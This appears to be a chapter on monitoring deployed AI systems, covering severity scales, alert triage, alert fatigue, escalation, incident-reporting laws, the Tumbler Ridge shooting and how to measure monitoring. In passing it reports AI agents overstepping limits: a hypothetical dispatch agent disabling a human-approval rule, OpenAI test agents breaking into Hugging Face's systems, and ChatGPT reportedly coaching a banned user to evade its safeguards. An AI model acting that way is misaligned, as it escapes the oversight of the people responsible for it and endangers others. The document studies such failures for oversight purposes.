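If alerts are sorted first by severity, their order depends heavily on how each level is defined, and researchers have not settled on one scale for AI failures. Some scales measure harm to people. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a World Health Organization scale to rate the potential harm of bad medical advice as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. "Severe" includes outcomes that require life-saving treatment or cause major permanent harm.

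*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts a four-level scale from a US military safety standard and attaches a response to each level. A catastrophic failure (L1) stops automated processing. A critical one (L2) requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff check a sample of marginal failures (L3), and software handles negligible ones (L4).

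*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an AI agent does when attacked, on a scale from L0 to L6. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means a control blocked the attempt. At L2 the agent completes a reversible action that affects only the current user, and at L3 it completes an irreversible one. L4 covers effects on other people or shared systems, L5 gaining extra access, and L6 a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

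This order suits security, where data leaving the user's account is a bad sign, but it is less suitable for accidents. An agent that permanently deleted a user's only copy of a thesis would score L3, while one that sent a stranger a mildly embarrassing note would score L4.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, uses five levels. The highest covers more than a million deaths or comparable damage, such as the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. The table shows roughly where the overdose would fall on each scale.

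| Scale | Highest level | The tenfold overdose | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization classes | Death | Severe or death | Failures that injure nobody, such as leaked data |
| Boston and colleagues | Failure of the whole process | Critical, as a materially wrong result | Comparing different kinds of harm |
| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | A chain of escalating actions | No clear place, because the chatbot only gave advice | Bad advice |
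| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than a million deaths | Far below the top | Daily alerts |

A single number can also hide what kind of harm occurred. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents, each rated separately from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. It treats the ratings as ordered but, unlike the RPN, doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal.

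Near misses are hard to rate on any scale. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, and other definitions cover events that could have caused it. If a parent notices the tenfold dose and throws the medicine away, the actual harm is zero, but the next parent may not notice. The chatbot's team should record both actual and potential harm, and decide how fast to respond based on the potential harm. The scale for attacks on agents rates a blocked attempt only L1, whatever the agent was trying to do, so a team using it would need to note separately that an agent had tried to wipe a hospital's records.

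A company could write its own scale with examples from its product, such as "a wrong opening time" and "a wrong dose for a child". Before the company uses the scale, two people should separately rate the same twenty past failures. If they often disagree by more than one level, the definitions need more work.

### A test of automated triage

Boston and colleagues also tested a triage system built on their four levels. The system sorted alerts about an early version of an AI agent that checks a company's records for an audit. They ran the agent on invoices, bank statements and similar documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of these companies, they ran it once on clean documents and once on documents with a planted error, such as a wrong total. The other 20 had only a clean run, for a total of 220 runs.

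The researchers knew of two faults in the agent. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. Eight monitors, all based on rules or simple statistics, examined the records of each run. Most of the statistical monitors flagged results more than two standard deviations from normal.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent critical findings to people and marginal ones to automatic tracking, with no human review. People received 243 findings, or 2.3 percent of the total.

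| Finding | Number | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted information did not match the document, mainly because the agent treated it as an invoice | 10,057 | Automatic tracking |
| Fewer documents processed than expected | 220 | People |
| Less complete extraction than in other runs | 23 | People |
| Other unusual results | 153 | Automatic tracking |

Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in review. But 220 of the 243 findings were the same false alarm, repeated once per run. The simulator had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system as documents, so half of the documents it expected did not exist. Removing duplicates would have left people with 24 findings to review. Boston and colleagues acknowledge the error when reporting their results, but in their conclusion they still present these findings as evidence of a gap in the agent.

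The invoice fault made the agent nearly useless, and the researchers argue that such faults should come first. But the findings about it went to automatic tracking, because the monitor that detected it had a preset level of "marginal". Sampling might eventually have brought the fault to someone's attention. A simple additional rule that opens one ticket for a person when a monitor raises an alert on every run would have worked faster.

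The monitors produced the same pattern of findings with and without the planted errors, because the invoice fault affected every document. The study therefore measures how much less people would have to read, but it cannot show whether they would find more of the errors that matter to an auditor.

It also has no error rate for the triage itself. The researchers fixed each monitor's severity in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether a particular finding deserved its level. The full method also considers probability and reach, but the test used severity alone. It involved one agent and used no language-model graders or data from real use. Such gaps are common in this field. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that many propose designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them in realistic conditions.

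### When serious failures are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the failures it looks for are rare enough. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them contain a serious failure. The detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 / 10,089 = 0.9 percent

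The base rate is the share of cases that are serious. People who ignore it tend to expect far too much of a detector that is "90 percent accurate", and security teams have the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one centre where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts involved a real attack.

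Security analysts typically have one to five minutes for each alert, according to *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025). At that speed, 10,089 alerts a day would take 168 to 841 hours to read, so the company would need 21 to 105 people each reading for eight hours a day.

A more sensitive detector that caught all 100 failures would barely change this, because it would add only ten true alerts and leave the 9,999 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the current detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000, instead of one in 100.

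The team could instead run the detector only where failures are more common. Suppose 80 of the 100 serious failures occur in 50,000 conversations about health. If the detector checks only those, it will produce 72 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so roughly one alert in eight is real. But it will miss all 20 serious failures in other conversations, 18 of which it would otherwise have caught.

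### Adding a second filter

Another option is to run every alert through a second filter. Suppose this filter also recognises 90 percent of serious failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, 81 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, but the second filter discards nine serious failures that the first one caught.

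That loss can be worth accepting. If staff have time for 500 alerts a day and pick them at random from the original 10,089, they will find four or five serious failures. With the second filter, they can read all 181 remaining alerts and could find 81.

However, the filters' errors may well be related. Suppose a novelist asks how a character might poison her husband. The first filter flags the conversation because of the subject, and a second one based on a similar model may do so for the same reason. Pan and colleagues cite research in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. The correct calculation for false alerts is:

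false alerts left = harmless conversations × P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

The last probability could be much higher than 1 percent. In the table's final row, the second filter repeats 30 percent of the first one's false alarms. It also keeps 97 percent of the true alerts, because failures that one filter detects easily are usually easy for the other to detect.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
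|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second filter with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second filter with related errors | 87 | 3,000 | 2.8% |

To learn which row applies, the team can have people label a few hundred alerts from the first detector, then test the second filter on those alerts. Testing it on ordinary conversations would make it look better than it is. Filters are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. To check for the wrong doses, the second filter could look up the drug in a database instead of asking another language model whether the answer seems dangerous.

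The second filter can also be a person. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security system in which an analyst reviews some alerts and the system acts on the rest automatically. When the analyst can review only 12 percent of alerts, the system responds to 97.1 percent of attacks and 12.6 percent of harmless events. When the analyst reviews every alert, the system responds to only 0.7 percent of harmless events, but its response rate for attacks also falls, to 88.5 percent.

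The decline occurs because the simulated analyst dismisses one in ten real attacks, and under full review every alert is subject to that error rate. These figures come from a calculation in which the analyst's accuracy stays the same no matter how many alerts it reviews.

The team should keep the alerts that the second filter rejects, whatever that filter is, and check a sample of them. In the independent example, the filter rejects 9,908 alerts, nine of which are real. A random sample of 200 has only about a 17 percent chance of including any of the nine. Sampling daily for a month would probably turn up a few, which is enough to see what kind of failure the filter misses but not to measure how often it misses them.

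### Alert fatigue

People who see too many false or unimportant alerts stop responding properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Most published measurements come from hospitals. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) cites studies in which 74 to 99 percent of alarms from patient monitors required no action. It also cites a study of patients with implanted devices in which 59.7 percent of the alerts were false.

Clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts, according to *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026). Overrides don't prove alert fatigue, because a doctor may have a good reason to ignore a warning. If 95 percent of warnings are wrong, a doctor who overrides 95 percent of them could be right every time. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how often people dismiss correct alerts and whether they do so more often as the number of alerts grows.

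More direct evidence comes from public health. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of statistical alerts a day. They gave up on the alerts and looked through the data by hand, so they missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in measures that did not appear first on the screen. They also could not tell whether a day without interesting alerts was calm or the thresholds were badly set.

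Making a detector more sensitive can lead reviewers to find fewer failures, because the extra false alerts tire them. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 serious failures and reviewers recognise 90 percent of those when they read the alerts, so they find 81. The team then lowers the alert threshold, and the detector flags 95 of the failures but produces twice as many false alerts. If the tired reviewers now recognise only 80 percent of the flagged failures, they find 76.

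Companies are trying to reduce analysts' workload by automating decisions about alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions a security tool that uses what it learned from analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. This could save a lot of time, but a tool that learns from exhausted analysts may also learn to dismiss the kinds of alerts they wrongly dismissed. Training it on fully investigated cases would be safer.

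A team can also start from the number of alerts its people can handle. Google's *On-Call* sets a target of no more than two incidents per shift, so that engineers have time to follow up on each one. A health chatbot's team with the same target could page engineers only for problems such as wrong doses, put other alerts in a daytime queue, and check which true alerts it would lose before raising a threshold. It can also put stronger signals at the top of the queue. In the hospital study of outliers, which used past records, 25 percent of the weakest alerts were correct, compared with 66 percent of stronger ones.

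To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, the team can add ten old, confirmed failures to the queue every week without telling reviewers which ones they are. The software has to mark them internally so that nobody switches off a working service because of one. A single week's result means little, since a drop from nine caught to seven could easily be chance. After three months the team will have about 130 cases and can compare busy weeks with quiet ones.

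## Escalating failures beyond the monitoring team

Most alerts don't need to go beyond the monitoring team. The team must escalate an alert when it lacks the authority to stop the harm, users may still act on a wrong answer, a law requires a report, or someone's life is in danger. All of these situations can arise within one hour, so a company should decide beforehand who calls whom.

### Who may stop a system

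Suppose the health chatbot's alert about tenfold doses arrives at two in the morning. The engineer on duty can see that the answers are wrong, but only the head of product is allowed to switch off a feature, and she won't read her messages until eight. At 200 wrong doses a day, another 50 families get a wrong dose during those six hours. If 1 percent of these doses cause serious injury, the delay causes half a serious injury on average.

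Switching off dose answers because of a false alert also inconveniences users. If the chatbot gives 2,000 dose answers a day, switching them off for six hours sends 500 people to look elsewhere. If only one such alert in ten is real, switching off immediately for twenty alerts would prevent about one serious injury (20 × 0.1 × 0.5) and inconvenience 10,000 people. Most people would accept that, so the engineer should be free to switch off dose answers alone, with no penalty if the alert turns out to be false.

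Bigger interventions can do more damage themselves, so they need more senior approval. The company might divide the decisions like this:

| Action | Who may decide at night | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one kind of answer | Engineer on duty | Tell the head of product by morning |
| Roll back to the previous version | Engineer on duty, if the team has recently tested that version | Save the faulty version for the investigation |
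| Shut down the whole chatbot | Manager on call, or the engineer if no manager answers within 15 minutes | Tell senior management immediately |
| Switch anything back on | Nobody | Two people decide in the morning, after testing the repair |

The 15-minute limit allows for the possibility that the manager is asleep. Restarting takes two people because doing it by mistake brings the harm back, whereas an unnecessary stop usually interrupts service for a few hours. OpenAI followed a similar order when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, changing the model's instructions before rolling the update back.

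These rules suit a service that people can do without for a night, but if a hospital switches off its sepsis alerts, a patient may get worse without anyone noticing. The hospital needs a fallback, such as more frequent checks by nurses, and a senior doctor should decide whether to switch off the alerts, with the engineer's advice. A company that rents its model, like the airline, can take down its own chatbot but can't roll back the vendor's model, so its contract should include a phone number that the vendor answers at night.

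The law leaves most decisions about escalation to companies. California Assembly staff noted that an early version of SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to name a person who can stop a model.

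### Warning users and calling for help

The company should message the families who already have a wrong dose as soon as it can, without waiting to find the cause. The message should tell them not to give the dose, where to find the correct one, and whom to call if the child has already taken the wrong one.

Working out who got a wrong answer may take hours. The company could instead warn all 2,000 people who asked about a dose in the past day, although this would needlessly alarm 1,800 of them. Warning everyone is reasonable when the error could poison someone, but excessive when it is a wrong opening time.

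If a user writes that her child has taken the medicine and won't wake up, the chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance, because she knows where she is and the company may know only her network address. It makes more sense for the company to call when the user can't or won't, or is threatening someone else. Engineers are rarely qualified to judge such messages, so the company also needs trained staff on call at night.

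### What companies must report to regulators

A report to a regulator mainly lets the authority check the repair and notice when several companies have the same problem. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's reporting duty as, among other things, an early warning system. A report will rarely stop a failure already in progress.

The duties cover different systems. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act apply to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own duties under the Act, which they can meet by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. California's law covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more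 than 10²⁶ computing operations. The US medical device rules (Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations) cover AI only when it counts as a device.

California and New York both require reports of critical safety incidents. In California, the term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon;
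- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The EU entries for Articles 72 and 73 follow Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York deadline, and Davis Polk, another law firm, identifies the recipient.

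| Legal text | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Selling a high-risk system | None; the provider monitors the system throughout its lifetime | No routine report; the monitoring plan goes into the technical file | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | As for Article 72 |
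| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Similar harms involving the model, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | 1 January 2026 |
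| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| US medical-device reporting | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so next time | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Already in force |

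The July 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They also changed parts of the chapter on monitoring and reporting, which includes Articles 72 and 73, but did not give that chapter a new starting date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, nevertheless gives the later dates for incident reporting. That makes sense, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

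The postponement also means that some older systems could cause serious harm without anyone having to report it under Article 73. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but drift can make a system fail even if nobody changes it. Public authorities' systems have until August 2030 to comply.

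Medical AI in the EU is mostly outside Article 73 as well. If a system is a medical device, its provider reports a death under the EU's device rules and uses Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights duties.

After a report, Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The rule is about investigations, so it should not stop an engineer from switching off a dangerous feature. But an engineer who edits instructions to see what fixes the problem could break the rule. Saving a complete copy of the system first, and experimenting only on the copy, avoids most of this risk.

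### One death and several deadlines

Suppose a Californian company with a large business in New York has trained a frontier model and signed the EU code. It also sells ambulance services an agent, built on that model, that ranks emergency calls. On Monday 6 March 2028, the agent puts a man in Lyon with chest pain at the bottom of the queue, and he dies. The ambulance service tells the company the same day. On Thursday, engineers discover that the agent had disabled a rule requiring a dispatcher's approval and conclude that the company had lost control of the agent.

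The company would then face these deadlines:

- **Friday 10 March:** California's 24-hour notice, if other ambulance services are still using the agent and another caller could die.
- **Sunday 12 March:** New York's 72-hour report.
- **Thursday 16 March:** the reports under Article 73 and the EU code, both to the AI Office because the company built both the model and the agent. Ten days is the maximum, and Article 73 requires a report as soon as the company suspects that the agent caused the death.
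- **Friday 24 March:** California's ordinary report.
- **Wednesday 5 April:** the report to the FDA, if the company also sells the agent in the United States as a medical device.

The European deadlines run from Monday, when the company learned of the death, and the two state deadlines run from Thursday, when it learned why the man died. California's deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which was written before lawmakers settled the final text. A company that investigates slowly could therefore delay both state reports, but not the European ones.

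If the engineers had instead found that the agent misheard the caller, the man's death would not have involved a loss of control. The European deadlines would be the same, but neither state would require a report.

The company therefore needs a written record of when it learned each fact. It should not wait for a full explanation before reporting, because the EU accepts an incomplete first report and California lets developers amend theirs. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

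### The Tumbler Ridge case

The laws in the table mostly concern harm an AI system has already caused. They would not have required OpenAI to warn the police in 2025 about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead inside the school, apparently by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

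OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025. The fullest official description of that decision is in a letter to Canada's minister for AI from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

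Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* repeats the Wall Street Journal's report, based on anonymous sources, that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. O'Leary's letter confirms the human review but does not mention a debate.

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which confirmed the contact. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to detect banned users who return. It reported that account to the police too.

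OpenAI's monitoring therefore worked until the last step. Software flagged the conversations, and people read them as part of the company's normal process. But OpenAI responded with a ban, which did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge or keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT.

The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, since an attack more than seven months away is not imminent. The weakness was in the rule, under which a possible danger with no date led only to an account ban. Castanet reports that police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. Officers who knew this might have taken the conversations more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers did. But they might also have visited again and taken no further action, so nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

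O'Leary's letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, describes changes that OpenAI had made or promised:

- Reviewers may refer a user who has not discussed a target, a method or a time, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence.
- Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return and periodically review the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

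O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She writes that the company began working with outside experts on those criteria "several months ago", which must have been before the attack. She does not say whether anyone applied the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. If reviewers had done so in time, they might have found Van Rootselaar's account.

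Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW.

More serious allegations followed in September 2026, when the magazine Mother Jones reported on some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), ChatGPT taught her how to get around its safeguards. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) adds that it reportedly gave her tips for avoiding another ban, which suggests that these conversations took place after her first ban. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report,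 which alleged that the chatbot advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories.

If these reports are accurate, a better rule for when to call the police would have addressed only part of the failure. OpenAI would also have needed to catch the model helping a banned user evade detection, for example by testing how it responds to such requests.

OpenAI now faces several lawsuits over the shooting. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

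### When to tell the police about a user

A lower threshold would let the police combine a conversation with information that OpenAI doesn't have, such as earlier visits to the home or access to guns. OpenAI sees only what a user types, so its reviewers will often find the evidence too weak when the police would not. A ban also stops OpenAI from monitoring the account, and the user can move to another account or chatbot.

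The first objection to it is false reports. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 200 users to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, it refers 3,000, including four of the five. The police then have 2,800 more people to look into and reach three more future attackers, about one for every 930 extra referrals. If the police prevent a third of the attacks by people they reach, the looser rule prevents one more attack a year.

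These figures are invented, and O'Leary's letter doesn't provide real ones. But future attackers are bound to be rare among people who write about violence, so most people referred under any loose rule would never have hurt anybody. They will include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts.

In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI defends its caution about contacting police by citing privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause. Both concerns are real, and an armed officer at the door can make things worse for someone in a mental health crisis. The privacy argument is weaker when the company's reviewers have already read the conversations, although giving those conversations to police is a much more serious step than closing an account.

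A looser rule might also discourage people from seeking help. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and a good reply could persuade them to call a helpline. If they expect a report to the police instead, they may say nothing, and then neither the chatbot nor the company's monitoring can help them. This is plausible, but OpenAI's statements contain no evidence of how often it happens. People planning an attack also have the strongest reason to learn which words to avoid, so a looser rule may catch fewer of them over time.

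The strongest objections are to police visits, but a referral doesn't have to lead to a visit. A company could send credible but less urgent cases to a specialist police unit, which would first check its own records. Suppose these checks rule out 2,700 of the 3,000 people referred, including one of the four future attackers. Officers would then make 300 visits and reach three attackers, or one in every 100 visits. Visiting all 3,000 people would reach all four attackers, or one in every 750 visits.

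The privacy problem would remain, because the police would still receive 3,000 people's conversations. The unit would need strict limits on how long it can keep those conversations and what else it can use them for. The company should also publish how many users it refers each year and how many of those cases the police consider serious. Without those numbers, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

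Whenever a company lowers its threshold for calling the police, it should also apply the new threshold to accounts it recently banned. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing a year's 10,000 bans would take 2,500 hours, a little more than a year's work for one person. A company of OpenAI's size could easily spare that time, and it could begin with the accounts whose reviewers had disagreed about calling the police.

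## Whether monitoring catches failures before people are harmed

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account more than seven months before the attack, and eight people still died. Monitoring therefore succeeds only if it detects a problem early, someone responds in a way that stops the failure, and fewer people are harmed than would have been without the check.

Suppose the airline's chatbot starts quoting an outdated refund window at noon. The nightly test finds the error at midnight, and an engineer corrects the document by 1 a.m. The test caught the error early and the fix worked, but how much the test helped depends on when the error would have been corrected without it. If a complaint would have led to the same correction at 9 a.m., the test prevented eight hours of wrong answers, at a time when most passengers are asleep. If nobody would have noticed until the airline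 began rejecting claims, the test prevented three weeks of wrong answers.

### What a delay costs

A team can estimate the size of a failure by multiplying three numbers:

B = r × p × t

Here B is the number of bad responses, r the number of requests per hour, p the share of requests that get a bad response, and t the number of hours until someone stops the failure. If a service handles 100,000 requests an hour and a fault affects 0.8 percent of them, it gives 800 bad responses an hour, or 19,200 in one day and 460,800 in 24 days. The 0.8 percent share and the 24-day duration match the first stage of Anthropic's routing error in August 2025. The traffic figure is invented, and some of the misrouted requests probably got good answers anyway.

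Suppose a nightly test has a 20 percent chance of detecting this fault each time it runs. Detection will take five runs on average, and since the fault can start at any time of day, the average lag is four and a half days. If engineers then take two days to repair the fault, users get a total of 124,800 bad responses. A test with a 40 percent chance of detection would reduce the total to 76,800. Halving the repair time instead would reduce it only to 105,600, so this team should improve its test first.

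To find how many bad responses the check prevents, the team has to replace t with the time saved. If the first test and the repair end the fault after six and a half days, and complaints would have ended it after 24, the check prevents 336,000 bad responses. If complaints would have ended it after seven days, the check prevents fewer than 10,000.

The number of bad responses is a poor measure of harm on its own. If one bad response in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, 460,800 bad responses over 24 days injure about 46 people, including about two on the first day. The same number of bad responses would be mostly a nuisance if the fault only put a stray Thai character into each answer.

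### Why published cases mislead

Nobody can measure how well monitoring works by counting the failures in the news. Suppose a company has 100 serious faults in a year, and its checks stop 90 of them before anyone is hurt. The company publishes three of these successes, and users and journalists uncover eight of the ten faults that got through. The public then knows of 11 faults, eight of which the checks failed to stop, so the failure rate appears to be 73 percent when it is actually 10 percent.

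At a second company, the checks stop 50 of 100 faults. It also publishes three successes, and outsiders find 40 of the failures, so the checks failed in 40 of its 43 public cases, or 93 percent. The two companies' public records look fairly similar, even though the second let five times as many faults through.

Failures that nobody notices are the worst failures of monitoring, and they distort the record in the opposite direction because they are never counted. Some of the 2026 incidents described below would have remained unnoticed if the companies had not searched their old records.

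### Planting faults and replaying old ones

A team that creates failures on purpose knows how many there were, so it can measure what share its monitoring catches. The airline could ask engineers outside the monitoring team to prepare 20 faults, such as an outdated policy document, a booking tool that returns blanks, and a router that sends a few messages to an older model. They would put each fault into a copy of the chatbot that receives copies of real messages, so no passenger would see the results. The staff on duty would get any alerts as usual, without knowing the fault was a test. For each fault, the team would record whether and how quickly an alert appeared, and whether the staff's response would have stopped the harm.

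If the checks catch 17 of the 20 faults, the measured detection rate is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent. Comparing two monitoring systems is even harder. Suppose a second system catches 12 of the same 20 faults, missing six that the first caught and catching one that the first missed. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in eight.

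The team also needs to run the copy without a planted fault, as a control. Boston and colleagues included such clean runs in their test of an auditing agent. Without them, the monitors' thousands of alerts might have looked like excellent detection of the planted errors.

Planted faults tend to make a monitoring system look more effective than it is, because engineers can plant only faults they can imagine, and the people who built the checks probably imagined the same ones. Few would have thought of Anthropic's caching bug, which appeared only after a user had left a session idle for an hour. This method also can't test whether the airline pays attention to passengers' complaints, because a copy of the chatbot receives none.

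Back-testing avoids the first of these problems by running today's checks on the records of a real failure. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in a test that did not use auto-review, the software that checks agents' actions in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the records, and its technical report states that the software would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions.

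This is useful evidence that the company already had a tool that could recognise the behaviour. But the report does not give the share of dangerous actions that auto-review caught, or the number of harmless actions it would have flagged on an ordinary day. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve some of its other monitoring software. Software tuned this way should do well on the same incident, so good results there are weak evidence that it would catch the next one.

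A fair back-test would use a version of the checks that the team had settled on before looking at the failure. The team would run it on data from several ordinary months as well as the month of the failure, and note the date of the first alert that a busy engineer would have taken seriously.

### Recalls of medical AI

Medicine has unusually good records of failures after release, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports from device makers, doctors and nurses in a database called MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE with safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries to study the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between November 1995 and August 2024.

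Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, or 4.8 percent. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days after authorisation. If a fault began after release, for instance with a software update, it went undetected for less time than these figures suggest. If a fault was there from the start and spoiled one scan in 100, a hospital running 100 scans a day through the device from authorisation would have had about 458 bad results by the median recall time.

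The median may also be too low because the study ended in August 2024 and missed later recalls of recently authorised devices. A device that the FDA authorised that summer had only weeks in which a recall could be counted.

Ren and colleagues found no matching adverse-event report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A regulator who relied on these two sources to notice problems before recalls would have had no warning of about half of them. The researchers searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports. Manufacturers may also have found some faults through their own tests, before anyone had anything to report.

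The other 21 devices had a report, but it may have come too late to serve as a warning. The study counted reports up to August 2024 and does not mention excluding those that came after a recall. Devices with only a European notice had about four times the recall risk of devices with no report, with a plausible range of one to 13 times. That link is partly circular because manufacturers publish such notices to announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may record the same event.

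FDA policy also limits what outsiders can see in the reports. For 552 of the 903 devices, manufacturers may submit grouped summaries of certain malfunctions instead of a separate report on each one. This saves a lot of paperwork for minor faults but makes it harder for researchers to tell when a problem began or whether it is spreading.

Many recalls may have had little to do with AI. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of the products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1 percent of those that were only software. A scanner with a bad cable can need a recall even if its AI model works. Among the recalled devices, the most common kinds of report concerned how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10). A device could have more than one kind of report.

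Testing before release seems to matter, though the raw recall rates make the evidence look stronger than it is. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. When Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between devices, the gap shrank. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

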